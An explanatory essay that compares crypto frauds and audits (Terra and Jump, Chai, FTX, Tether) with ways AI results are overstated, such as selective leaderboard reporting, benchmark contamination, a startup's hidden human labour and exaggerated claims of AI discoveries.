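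The first-digit test's good result may overstate how well it would have worked for an outsider. Aloosh and Li could separate the wash trades from the rest before counting digits, but an outsider would have seen all the trades mixed together, about 98 percent of them ordinary. The test is better suited to an exchange that fakes most of its volume than to one that fakes a little.

Cong and colleagues warn that wash traders can learn from their research and adjust. The people who run the ranking websites CoinMarketCap and CoinGecko also learned from it and stopped ranking exchanges by volume alone, which reduced the reward for faking volume.

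### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, run by a group called LMArena, became to AI models roughly what CoinMarketCap was to exchanges. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A formula converts the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64 percent of the time. A developer can't just memorize the answers, because visitors keep bringing new questions, but it can choose which model to enter.

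*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that developers could test many versions of a model under code names and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had ten. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

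If a developer enters 27 equally good versions, each with a true score of 1,200, and the limited number of votes gives each measured score a standard error of 10 points, most scores will fall between about 1,180 and 1,220. If the developer publishes only the highest, it will on average be about 1,220, which is two standard errors too high. The table gives the expected gain for other numbers of versions, assuming independent and normally distributed errors.

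| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

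LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

LMArena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated versions that differed in quality, but their two headline results are inconsistent. In one passage, testing ten versions gains about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 gains about 50. LMArena objected that the gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about five points, according to the table. The Cohere scores had standard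 errors about twice as large, so a developer that chose the highest of 27 such scores would gain around 20 points.

LMArena also said, correctly, that the bias disappears as new votes come in, but how fast depends on whether the old votes still count. If a developer picks its top-scoring version after 2,000 votes and the site adds 2,000 new votes to the same total, half of the lucky gain remains. If the site counts only the new votes, the gain disappears immediately. LMArena planned to mark a score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. According to the table, a developer that tested ten versions could still get about three quarters of the gain from testing 27, without the provisional label.

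Luck explains only part of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring version. If one version really is better, testing 27 is a good way to find it, and LMArena argued that helping developers do so is part of its purpose. Customers benefit only if the developer sells them the version that won.

Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 on LMArena's leaderboard that differed from the model it released. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labeled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. The released model gave plainer answers, without the chatty style and emojis that voters had seen. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests that voters had judged. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have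 made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When LMArena tested the released version, it scored below several older models, including GPT-4o.

### Test answers in the training data

A developer can also raise a model's score through its training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. A model that has seen them may repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen unintentionally.

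The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Usually only the developer can do that, and a search for matching words will miss questions that have been translated or paraphrased.

Outsiders can check whether a model has memorized a benchmark by rewriting the questions. Suppose a benchmark asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 2:15 and travels 180 kilometers at 60 kilometers an hour. The answer is 5:15. A tester changes the departure to 2:40, the distance to 210 kilometers and the speed to 70, which makes the correct answer 5:40. A model that still answers 5:15 has probably memorized the original.

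More often the evidence is a drop in the overall score. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 original questions right but only 156 of 200 rewritten ones, a fall from 90 to 78 percent. The standard error of that difference is under four points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the rewritten questions might be harder. To check, the tester can give both sets to a model whose training ended before the benchmark was published. If that model also drops by 12 points, the new questions are harder. This older model serves as a baseline, as the licensed exchanges did in the trading study.

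A developer can get a model to pass a rewritten test by training it on thousands of variations of the same train problem, without making it much better at anything else. Singh and colleagues studied this sort of narrow improvement by training versions of a model on the same amount of data but varying how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The extra Arena data helped little on other tasks.

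LMArena objected that the result may not apply to the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. That is a fair objection to the exact figure, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of question and hardly at all on others, without having seen the test answers.

Entirely new problems are a stronger check because the model can't have learned the answers or close copies of them. Recent results in mathematics suggest that contamination explains little of the models' success. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro did no worse on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI hadn't seen than on those it had, and in 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved most of First Proof's problems, which had no published solutions. Contamination is still a problem when comparing models with similar scores, because a few memorized answers can determine which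 model ranks higher.

### Public trades and private test logs

The tests on first digits, round numbers and large trades do not work on AI scores. They worked on trading data because exchanges published hundreds of millions of individual trades, and researchers knew roughly what honest trading looks like. A developer usually publishes only one score per benchmark, and there is no known pattern that the first digits of honest scores should follow. Vote records from public leaderboards are a partial exception, because someone who used a program to vote for one model might leave detectable patterns.

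Comparison with an honest baseline does work for AI scores. Testers can use new or rewritten problems, and a model that cannot have seen the old ones, as baselines. Bitwise's simplest method, comparing a large claim with what anyone could observe, also works. Llama 4's users did much the same when they noticed that the model they had downloaded didn't write like the one on the leaderboard.

Detecting selective reporting requires a record of every attempt. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish the score of every version a developer submits, with no option to withdraw it, and cap the number each developer can test at once, perhaps at three. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, could do this because every vote passes through its system. When a developer runs a benchmark on its own computers, nobody outside sees the discarded results, and a reader can't tell whether a score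 came from a single test or was the best of 27. The check therefore carries over with changes. The developer has to disclose how many versions it tried, and somebody with access to its logs has to confirm the number.

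## Hidden help behind systems described as automatic

An AI developer could publish the score of every version it tested and still leave out how much of the work people had done. Terraform Labs, the company behind the Terra blockchain, hid similar help. It said a program kept its stablecoin at one dollar. When the price fell in May 2021 and the program did not bring it back, Terraform secretly arranged for a trading firm to buy the coin, then credited the program with the recovery.

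### The exchange between TerraUSD and Luna

Terraform linked TerraUSD (UST) to a second token, Luna, whose price could move freely, rather than backing it with dollars in a bank. Anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of new Luna, or a dollar's worth of Luna for one new UST. The system destroyed the tokens that users handed in.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Tai Mo Shan Limited* (2024) gives the example of UST at 95 cents. If Luna is at $80, a trader can buy 100,000 UST for $95,000, swap them for 1,250 Luna worth $100,000, and sell the Luna for a $5,000 profit before fees. Each such trade adds a buyer of UST and removes some UST from circulation, so the price should rise until it reaches a dollar and the profit disappears. If UST rises to $1.05, traders can do the reverse, swapping $100,000 of Luna for 100,000 UST and selling them for $105,000.

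Each swap out of UST creates more Luna, so the traders profit at the expense of everyone who already holds it. As long as plenty of people want Luna, an extra 1,250 coins hardly matter.

When people leave UST, the system pays them in Luna, which is worth only what somebody will give for it. *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Schoar and Makarov, 2023) likens UST to convertible debt that never falls due. The holder has an IOU that the company will never repay in cash but will always exchange for a dollar's worth of its own shares, so the IOU is worthless if nobody wants the shares.

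A small hypothetical version has 1 million Luna and 50 million UST, and the UST holders all leave in five batches of 10 million. The prices in the table are invented because the size of each fall depends on how frightened buyers are. Under the rule, the number of new Luna coins for each batch is $10 million divided by the price.

| Price of Luna | New Luna created for 10 million UST | Total Luna afterward |
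|---|---|---|
| $80 | 125,000 | 1.1 million |
| $40 | 250,000 | 1.4 million |
| $4 | 2.5 million | 3.9 million |
| $0.40 | 25 million | 28.9 million |
| $0.04 | 250 million | 278.9 million |

Someone who owned 1 percent of all Luna at the start owns less than 0.004 percent at the end. Luna holders see this coming and sell early, which lowers the price, so the next batch of UST creates even more Luna. *What Drives the (In)stability of a Stablecoin?* (2023) calls this loop by its common name, a "death spiral".

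The real spiral came in May 2022. Many people held UST because a lending program called Anchor paid 19.5 percent a year on it. Liu and colleagues found that Anchor could pay this rate only with subsidies, which had reached $6 million a day by April. On May 7, two large accounts withdrew 375 million UST from Anchor. Over three days of the run that followed, the supply of Luna grew from 1 billion coins to 6 trillion and its price fell from $80 to almost nothing.

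### Jump's purchases in May 2021

The system had already failed a smaller test a year earlier. On May 23, 2021, UST began to fall sharply and went below 92 cents. In theory, a trader could then make more than eight cents on every coin by swapping it for Luna, but during a panic the trader has to sell the Luna before its price drops by more than the expected profit. Liu and colleagues think that this uncertainty and the swap fees put many people off using the exchange in 2022, and the same problem may explain why too few traders used it in 2021.

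That day Terraform verbally agreed with Tai Mo Shan, a subsidiary of the trading firm Jump, to release all the Luna it still owed under earlier contracts. Those contracts gave Jump the right to buy Luna for as little as 30 cents a coin, according to *Jump Trading made $1.28 billion by secretly propping up Terra* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023). Jump bought UST that day and on the days after, and the price went back to a dollar.

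Accounts of the deal's size differ. According to the SEC's 2024 order, Jump accumulated more than $20 million of UST and made about $73 million by selling the additional Luna. Quiroz-Gutierrez, drawing on the SEC's earlier court filings, reports that Jump bought more than 62 million UST and gained $1.28 billion. The larger gain seems to cover the whole arrangement for buying Luna at 30 to 50 cents, while the order's figure covers only what Jump received under the amended agreement.

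The design was supposed to work because the discount on UST alone would attract buyers, but Terraform had to add a separate reward. Jump arguably did what the design required of traders by buying UST when it was cheap, but it also built up a large holding, which the SEC found was a departure from its usual trading. UST might have recovered anyway, a little later, but Jump's purchases made it impossible to know.

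Kwon, Terraform's chief executive, said the algorithm had produced the recovery. Anyone who looked up the price would have agreed, since UST was back at a dollar. Customers watching an exchange could also see heavy buying, but they could not tell that one firm with a private deal was doing much of it. To check Terraform's explanation, they needed to know who had bought UST and what the buyer had been promised.

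The false explanation did more damage than the original fall in price. Investors thought UST had survived a crisis unaided, and its total market value grew about ninefold over the following year. When its price fell again, supporting it would have taken far more money than in 2021.

### Chai's copied payments

Terraform also said people were using its blockchain for ordinary shopping. Its main example was Chai, a Korean payment app, which had supposedly settled billions of dollars of purchases on Terra. The claim was valuable because crypto had few everyday uses.

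Chai settled its payments through conventional financial networks. In *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes an automated process that copied the transactions onto the blockchain afterward. Suppose a customer pays for a coffee with Chai. The café gets its money through those networks. Then a program makes a matching transfer of Terra stablecoins, which looks like a payment for the coffee in the public record.

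The coins for this came partly from a supply of about a billion that Terraform created when it launched the blockchain. Kwon misused at least $145 million of that supply, according to *Do Kwon Pleads Guilty To Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Some of it also funded trading bots that manipulated prices on Mirror, an investment app that Kwon had falsely described as outside his control.

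These copied transfers could pass every check that a blockchain performs. The network confirms that the sender has the right key and enough coins, and that everyone's copy of the list matches, but it can't check whether a café got paid. A public record can prove that somebody made an entry at a certain time, but connecting the entry to a real event takes other evidence.

The claim about Chai could be checked against the banking records, or more simply by asking whether the payments would have stopped if the blockchain had. They would not have. Asking whether a system would still work without a particular part is a good way to test any claim about how it works, because it doesn't require understanding the whole system. SecureBio did something similar when it tested OpenAI's model with the filters off.

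Even accurate public records didn't protect everyone. Anyone could see the subsidies to Anchor on the blockchain, but Liu and colleagues found that richer and more sophisticated investors left first and lost much less, while many smaller ones left late or bought more during the crash because the price looked low.

### The verdict and the criminal case

The SEC sued Terraform and Kwon in February 2023, nine months after the crash. They denied the allegations and fought the agency's demands for evidence as far as the Supreme Court. The case went to a jury in April 2024, and the evidence included contracts and messages that no UST buyer had been able to see.

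The SEC's filings included the 2019 contract that lent Jump's subsidiary 30 million Luna. They also included an email in which Kwon told investors about an "important arrangement" with Jump, so at least a few people outside the two companies knew something. Jump Crypto's president and a co-founder declined to answer certain questions, citing their right not to incriminate themselves, as did Terraform's former head of business development. *A closer look at SEC's jury win in Terraform crypto fraud action* (Powell, 2024) notes that jurors in a civil case may count such silence against a defendant.

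After a nine-day trial, the jury took less than two hours to find Terraform and Kwon liable for fraud, deciding that Terraform had acted recklessly and Kwon intentionally. They agreed to pay more than $4.5 billion, according to the SEC's *Terraform and Kwon to Pay $4.5 Billion Following Fraud Verdict* (2024). Terraform was bankrupt by then, and the SEC spoke of returning hundreds of millions of dollars to investors, a small part of the roughly $40 billion that had disappeared. Jump's subsidiary later agreed to pay about $123 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, including that it had negligently misled the public about UST.

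Kwon pleaded guilty to criminal charges in August 2025, and in December a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. His plea makes the main facts about Jump and Chai unusually well established. But it came more than four years after the secret purchases, long after the people who relied on the algorithm had lost their money.

### Nate's shopping app

Companies have made similar claims about AI. Nate, a New York startup, promised that its app could buy anything from any online shop with one tap. A customer pressed "buy" on a pair of sneakers, and AI supposedly chose the size, filled in the address and paid. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million from investors.

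The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that people did nearly all of this by hand. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center. These are accusations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) called the case the first of its kind to head for trial rather than a settlement. The alleged method did not begin with AI, as the law firm's other examples include a company that filmed its truck rolling downhill as though it were driving under its own power.

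Before one fund invested, Saniger arranged for one of the fund's employees to buy something through the app, and the purchase appeared to succeed. According to the complaint, Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He also gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete those investors' later orders quickly. A buyer's own test is usually better than a seller's demonstration, but it loses much of its value when the seller knows who the buyer is.

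The same employee then rightly asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger answered that success ranged from 93 to 97 percent, and was above 99 percent on the sites that Nate's customers used most. His answer covered "the automation piece only" and assumed a set of users who fairly represented the whole world, an assumption he would not have needed if he had counted last month's orders. The SEC alleges that workers were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time, and that an employee later told Saniger the automation rate was "essentially zero".

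Nate had a dashboard that showed its actual automation rate, but prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and called the figures a trade secret. A company may have good reasons to keep its code private, but it's hard to see how a competitor could copy an AI system from the percentage of orders it completes.

An investor without the dashboard could still have looked for signs of human labor. Saniger allegedly told one fund that an average order took ten seconds. If each order instead took a worker three minutes, and 100 workers were on duty, then the last of 500 orders placed at once from accounts Nate didn't recognize would take about 15 minutes. Software can have delays too, but a queue like that would be a reason to ask how much Nate spent on wages.

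Nate's shoppers still got their sneakers, though presumably with a stranger typing in their billing details. The use of human workers mattered a great deal to investors, who were paying for a business that could handle ten times as many orders without ten times as many workers. In June 2022 the news site The Information published doubts about Nate's AI. The company failed to raise more money, closed in January 2023 and left its investors with almost nothing.

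According to the SEC, Nate did automate a significant share of its orders from the fall of 2021, but it used simple bots that had to be set up for each website. Saniger had dismissed such bots in his pitch to investors because they broke whenever a shop changed its pages. So by then, investors needed to know what kind of automation Nate used as well as its true automation rate.

### Ten Erdős problems that others had solved

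People disagree about how much of a frontier developer's result came from something other than the model. They rarely dispute that the AI works at all, since these models plainly do a great deal.

In October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the hundreds of open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The website listed a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the ten.

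Weil deleted the post. Nobody had staged anything, and the researchers who did the search had described it as a search. The work was useful, since finding an old proof written in different terminology can take a specialist days. But finding an existing proof and inventing one are different abilities, and a reader of Weil's post would have credited GPT-5 with inventing one.

The correction came quickly because Bloom knew what "open" meant on the site, and because anyone could look up the papers. A computer check of the proofs would not have helped, since it only tests whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. Anyone reading the model's log would have seen a search followed by a citation, which would have settled the matter at once. The claim was wrong about those ten results, but it was a fair guess about what models would later be able to do. Models have since solved some Erdős problems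 themselves, including the two that GPT-6 Astra solved in Adamczewski and Bloom's test.

### A compiler and a spanning-tree algorithm

Anthropic gave a much fuller account of a compiler that its model built in early 2026. A compiler is a program that turns code people can read into instructions for a machine. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described setting 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write one. They produced about 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The result could compile Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anthropic summarized the project by saying it had given the models the task and "(mostly) walked away".

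Most of the criticism concerned what was set up before the agents were left to work alone. Carlini had written the software that kept them working and had put a lot of effort into the tests that showed whether they were making progress. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug in Linux, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the files, so that each agent could look for errors in a different part. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Some early users reported that the new compiler failed on "Hello world", the first program in most textbooks, because it couldn't find standard files on their computers.

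Critics also objected to the term "clean-room", which Anthropic used because the agents had no internet access while they worked. The term usually means that the programmers have never seen the code they are imitating, but Claude's training data very probably included the source code of existing compilers. That makes the result a weaker guide to how the same agents would do on software with no well-known predecessor, thorough test collection or finished version to compare with. The achievement still isn't trivial, because a human compiler writer would have studied existing compilers too.

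Unlike in Nate's case, critics got much of their material from Carlini's own article, in which he listed the help from GCC and said that the compiled programs ran slowly. Anthropic also published the code, so others could run it and find more faults. A reader can reasonably conclude that the models wrote the compiler and that a skilled engineer designed the conditions that made this possible. The word "mostly" is harder to interpret because it could cover a few restarts or several days of redesigning tests. The $20,000 also does not include Carlini's time.

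In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song stated in a paper what they had done and what an AI had done. The paper presented a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method uses no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the work.

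This statement deserves more trust than it would if it came from OpenAI. A developer gains when its model gets the credit, but academics build careers on having ideas, so these three gave away credit they could have tried to keep. They did gain something, since their names are on the paper. "Minimal" is also a judgment, and a researcher who has spent a week talking to a model may honestly misremember which of them first suggested the useful step.

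### Records of who did the work

Six kinds of record would settle most disputes of this sort:

- The prompts, along with any tests, tools and standing instructions that people prepared beforehand. Much of the human skill in the compiler project went into these.
- A full log of what the model did, including its searches and the files it opened.
- The failed attempts. If a mathematician reads 50 proposed proofs and publishes the only good one, the model wrote every word of it, but the mathematician did the choosing.
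- Every human intervention, with its time and exact wording.
- The cost of the whole project, including wages. Nate's payments to its contractors would have alarmed any investor who saw them.
- A repeat by someone with no stake in the result.

Somebody who understands the subject has to read the messages a person sent to the model, because counting them doesn't show how much the person helped. If a model works on a proof for 30 hours and receives three messages that all say "continue", it has done the mathematics alone. But if one of the three says "try splitting the network into clusters first", and that turns out to be the central idea, the person has done part of the mathematics.

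A log can also be misleading, as Chai's transactions were. It may accurately list every command but omit that an engineer repaired a file on another computer, or that a person wrote a message labeled as the model's. The developer also keeps the log and could edit it before publication. An outsider can guard against this by watching a run from the start on a machine that the developer's staff can't reach, much as Nate's app could have been tested without its contractors.

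The remaining kind of evidence, an independent repeat, is the strongest of the six but easy to misread. Models don't give the same answer every time. If a model succeeds on a task once in 20 tries on average, an honest tester who makes 20 attempts has about a 36 percent chance of seeing no success at all. If the developer has said that the model succeeds half the time, five failures in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time, and the tester has good reason to object. So a repeat tests the claim properly only when the developer has stated a success rate, and stating one honestly requires the record of failed attempts.

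Once the first result is public, the repeat also needs a new task, because later models may have trained on the compiler's code or the spanning-tree paper. A tester could ask for a compiler for a newly invented language.

The check that exposed Terraform can be adapted to AI. The SEC needed private contracts, messages and trading records, which it got only after a long legal fight. The evidence should be easier to assemble for AI, because a developer's computers can record nearly everything its model does as the work happens. But the evidence won't include what people did away from those computers unless somebody writes it down at the time.

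## What audits of FTX and Tether did and did not establish

The SEC had to go to court to see Terraform's private contracts, but companies share their records more willingly with accountants they have hired. The exchange FTX and the stablecoin company Tether both had accountants examine their finances during the years when, according to regulators, the companies were misleading the public about those finances. The usefulness of the resulting reports depended on what the accountants had agreed to examine and how thoroughly they examined it.

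### Audits and limited-scope reports

In an audit, an independent auditor examines a company's accounts under professional standards and gives an opinion on them as a whole, normally that they "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. A mistake is material if it is big enough to change a sensible reader's decision. Auditors can't check every transaction, so they test the ones where error or fraud seems most likely.

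A limited-scope report covers narrower questions than an audit, often chosen with the client, and gives no opinion on the accounts as a whole. Suppose the soda company behind Colacoin says that it has $1 million in the bank. It hires an accountant to confirm this, and she sees $1 million on the June 30 bank statement and writes a truthful report. But the company borrowed the money on June 29 and has to repay it on July 2. The report doesn't mention the loan because nobody asked about loans. An auditor would have had to ask, since debts belong in the accounts too, and would probably have found the loan by checking the July payments.

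The SEC's public bulletin *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution* lists other differences. Only a registered accounting firm can perform the audits that SEC rules require, but almost anybody can write a limited report. The usual rules on independence from the client may not apply to such a report, and the client may be completely free to set its terms.

In the United States, auditors of companies listed on a stock exchange must follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that inspects their work. Audits of private companies usually follow the standards of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and the PCAOB doesn't inspect them. FTX's international business and Tether both had audits under the AICPA's standards.

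### FTX's two auditors

FTX ran one exchange for Americans and another for everyone else. The firm Armanino audited the American exchange for 2020 and 2021, according to CoinDesk's *Meet the Metaverse Nightclub–Loving Audit Firm That Presided Over FTX’s Financials* (2022). Prager Metis audited the international one from its opening in 2019 to the end of 2021. Neither firm audited Alameda Research, the trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. After the collapse, FTX's new management could not find any audited accounts for Alameda.

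Francine McKenna, who teaches accounting at the Wharton School, told Quartz that FTX used two auditors so that neither would see the whole company. She may be right, but the split doesn't explain much of what went wrong, because Prager Metis had plenty of evidence about Alameda in its own files.

Bankman-Fried publicly boasted that FTX had passed its audits. This was true in a narrow sense, because Prager Metis signed favorable opinions in July 2021 and April 2022. But a favorable opinion is about whether the accounts are fair, not whether customers' money is safe, and people can easily take "passed" to mean that the money is safe.

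The audit opinions themselves were poorly supported, according to the SEC's 2024 complaint against Prager Metis. FTX wanted to sell shares to the public, which requires audited accounts, and had failed to find a firm willing to do the work. Prager Metis first met FTX while still deciding whether to take the job. One partner wrote afterward that the records seemed to omit billions of dollars in assets and significant dealings between FTX and related companies. The partner in charge, Francis Decker, went ahead anyway. He later explained that he had thought customers sent their dollars "into the blockchain", but documents FTX had given the auditors showed that customers wired the money to Alameda's bank accounts.

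FTX also told the auditors that it lent money to Alameda. The auditors recorded this in a single line, accepting that Alameda borrowed on the same terms as any other customer, and reused the document the next year. By then Alameda's debt had grown from zero to $1.2 billion, about 44 percent of FTX's assets.

Auditors often check a debt by asking the debtor to confirm it, which works because a debtor has no reason to admit to owing money it doesn't owe. Prager Metis got a confirmation from Alameda, but Bankman-Fried, who controlled both Alameda and FTX, signed it, so it wasn't independent. The confirmation also didn't show that Alameda could repay the money. FTX had sent two payments of exactly $400 million each to a bank account that Alameda used to misappropriate customer funds, and the auditors never properly investigated what the payments were for.

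Prager Metis agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty to settle the FTX case without admitting the allegations, according to the SEC (2024). At the same time, it settled a second case over its contracts for more than 200 audits and other reviews, which made clients cover some of the firm's legal risk. That protection gives an auditor less to fear from signing a careless opinion, and the SEC argued that it meant Prager Metis was not truly independent.

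The SEC barred Francis Decker from practicing before it as an accountant, with a right to apply for reinstatement after two years (*In the Matter of Francis Decker, CPA*, 2026). He too settled without admitting the findings, so no court has tested the SEC's account of the audits. The agency's complaint does reproduce some of the documents, including the one-line note and Bankman-Fried's signatures.

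### What FTX's code did

The most damaging facts about FTX came out at Bankman-Fried's criminal trial in October 2023. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX and wrote much of its software, testified after pleading guilty to fraud. He hoped to avoid prison, which gave him a reason to please the prosecutors, but they also had FTX's code as evidence.

FTX's insurance fund was supposed to cover losses if a large customer's trades went badly wrong, and FTX published the fund's size on its website. Wang testified, as Unchained reports, that the software multiplied the day's trading volume by a random number and divided by a billion. In a hypothetical example, $10 billion of trading and a random number of 7,000 would give $70,000. A figure produced this way varies with trading volume and looks irregular, so a customer watching it would have had little reason to be suspicious. FTX had also tweeted that the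 fund held five million FTT, FTX's own token. Wang said it held none, and that the fund contained less than the published amount.

The other revelation was that Wang had changed FTX's software so that Alameda's account could have a negative balance, meaning Alameda could take out more than it had put in. On most exchanges, a customer who borrows to trade has to put up collateral, and the exchange closes the customer's positions if losses threaten to exceed it. On July 31, 2019, Bankman-Fried tweeted that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". The code records showed that Wang had approved the exemption the same day, according to Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried wanted to shut down trading firm Alameda*.

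FTX later gave Alameda a credit line of $65 billion, as Neumeister (2023) reports in *FTX cofounder testifies he and Sam Bankman-Fried let crypto hedge fund Alameda*. Only a few dozen other customers had a credit line of even $1 million, and none of them could withdraw the money. Wang said the privileges began because Alameda was the main firm standing ready to buy and sell on the new exchange. That role might justify some special treatment, but it doesn't explain why Alameda could take customers' money out of FTX and spend it on property. By Wang's calculation, Alameda owed $14 billion in September 2022.

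An audit of the accounts could easily have missed the fake insurance figure, because a number on a website isn't normally part of the accounts. Somebody with access who thought to ask to see the fund could have exposed the fake in an afternoon by comparing the amount in the fund with the amount on the website.

Auditors don't usually read a trading company's software line by line, so they could reasonably have missed the exemption for Alameda in the code, but they should have found its effects. A list of customer accounts, sorted from the lowest balance to the highest, would probably have had Alameda at the top. The obvious next questions were why FTX let one customer owe so much, what its credit limit was and whether it could pay. The auditors could have asked these questions even without the list, because the $1.2 billion debt was in FTX's own accounts.

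FTX had also left its customers' cash and tokens off its balance sheet, as companies that only hold property for others can sometimes do. As a result, its accounts showed neither the deposits nor the obligation to return them. An auditor who asked whether Alameda kept the customers' cash separate from its own would have learned that it did not, and that the accounts therefore omitted FTX's largest debt.

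According to Business Insider, Armanino defended its work by saying that nobody had hired it to examine FTX's internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent mistakes and theft. Private companies don't have to commission an opinion on those controls. That's a fair point about what Armanino had promised, but auditors must still understand the controls relevant to the accounts under the standards cited in the SEC's order against Decker. FTX approved invoices over Slack, an office chat program, which should have led any auditor to test more transactions.

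### Tether's missing dollars

Tether promised that it kept a dollar, or the equivalent in ordinary currency, for each USDT token it sold. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2021), which polices futures markets, found that this was false for much of the period from June 2016 to February 2019. In a sample of 26 months, Tether had enough currency in its accounts on only 27.6 percent of days. Fortune (2021) reports that between June and September 2017 Tether never had more than $61.5 million, which was about 14 cents per token when the number of tokens passed 442 million.

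Tether hired an accounting firm to review its reserves as of a date Tether chose in advance. Before that date, the exchange Bitfinex, which was run by the same people as Tether, moved more than $382 million into Tether's bank account. The accountants could have confirmed every dollar in the account without learning how much Tether held on an ordinary day.

If the accountants had picked a day at random from the CFTC's sample, they would have had about a 72 percent chance of finding a shortfall. With three random days, the chance of finding at least one would have been 1 − 0.276³, or 98 percent. These checks would have cost little more than checking the date Tether chose, provided that the accountants could see bank statements from past dates instead of announcing their visits.

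The CFTC also found that Tether and Bitfinex had at least 29 arrangements in which outside parties held funds without a written contract. Tether agreed to pay a $41 million fine. Its general counsel, Stuart Hoegner, replied that the company had always had adequate reserves and had never failed to redeem a token, according to The Block's *CFTC fines Tether and Bitfinex $42.5 million over USDT backing*.

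Hoegner's answer doesn't flatly contradict the CFTC. The agency counted only currency in Tether's own accounts, because that was what Tether had promised, while Tether also counted other assets and money it was owed. The share of days on which Tether could have paid its debts may therefore have been a good deal higher than the CFTC's 27.6 percent. The record on redemptions is weaker evidence, because a company with 14 cents for each token can repay everyone who asks as long as holders redeem no more than about one token in seven at once.

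New York's attorney general had also been investigating, and fought a long court battle to enforce a subpoena against Bitfinex and its affiliates, according to the law firm Hunton. The dispute was partly about a loan from Tether to Bitfinex, which had lost several hundred million dollars. Bitfinex and Tether (2021) said they had cooperated fully and handed over more than 2.5 million pages. They admitted no wrongdoing but paid $18.5 million and agreed to give New York quarterly reports on Tether's reserves for two years, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Exchange Bitfinex Settles With New York to End Probe* (2021).

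### KPMG's opinion on 2025

For years Tether published quarterly attestations, in which an accountant confirms what the reserves were on a particular day. These limited-scope reports had the same weakness as the earlier review, because a company could borrow money for the day of the check, though this gets harder as the company grows. A friendly exchange can lend $382 million for a day, but nobody could easily lend Tether $100 billion at the end of every quarter without other people noticing. The attestations were therefore decent evidence against an enormous shortfall in the reserves and poor evidence against a small one.

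Tether said it couldn't get a full audit because the big accounting firms feared for their reputations and crypto lacked standard rules. In March 2026 it announced that it had signed one of the four largest firms (Garcia, 2026). In August that firm, KPMG, gave an unqualified opinion on Tether's 2025 accounts, meaning one without reservations. KPMG confirmed this to reporters, according to Investing.com's *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026).

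Roberts (2026), in *Tether has the gold*, reports that KPMG staff spent weeks in a Swiss vault checking the roughly 150 tons of gold bars that back Tether's separate gold token. The audit found that Tether's reserves exceeded its liabilities by $6.8 billion. Roberts thinks the audit should finally end the theory that Tether's $183 billion of USDT lacks proper backing.

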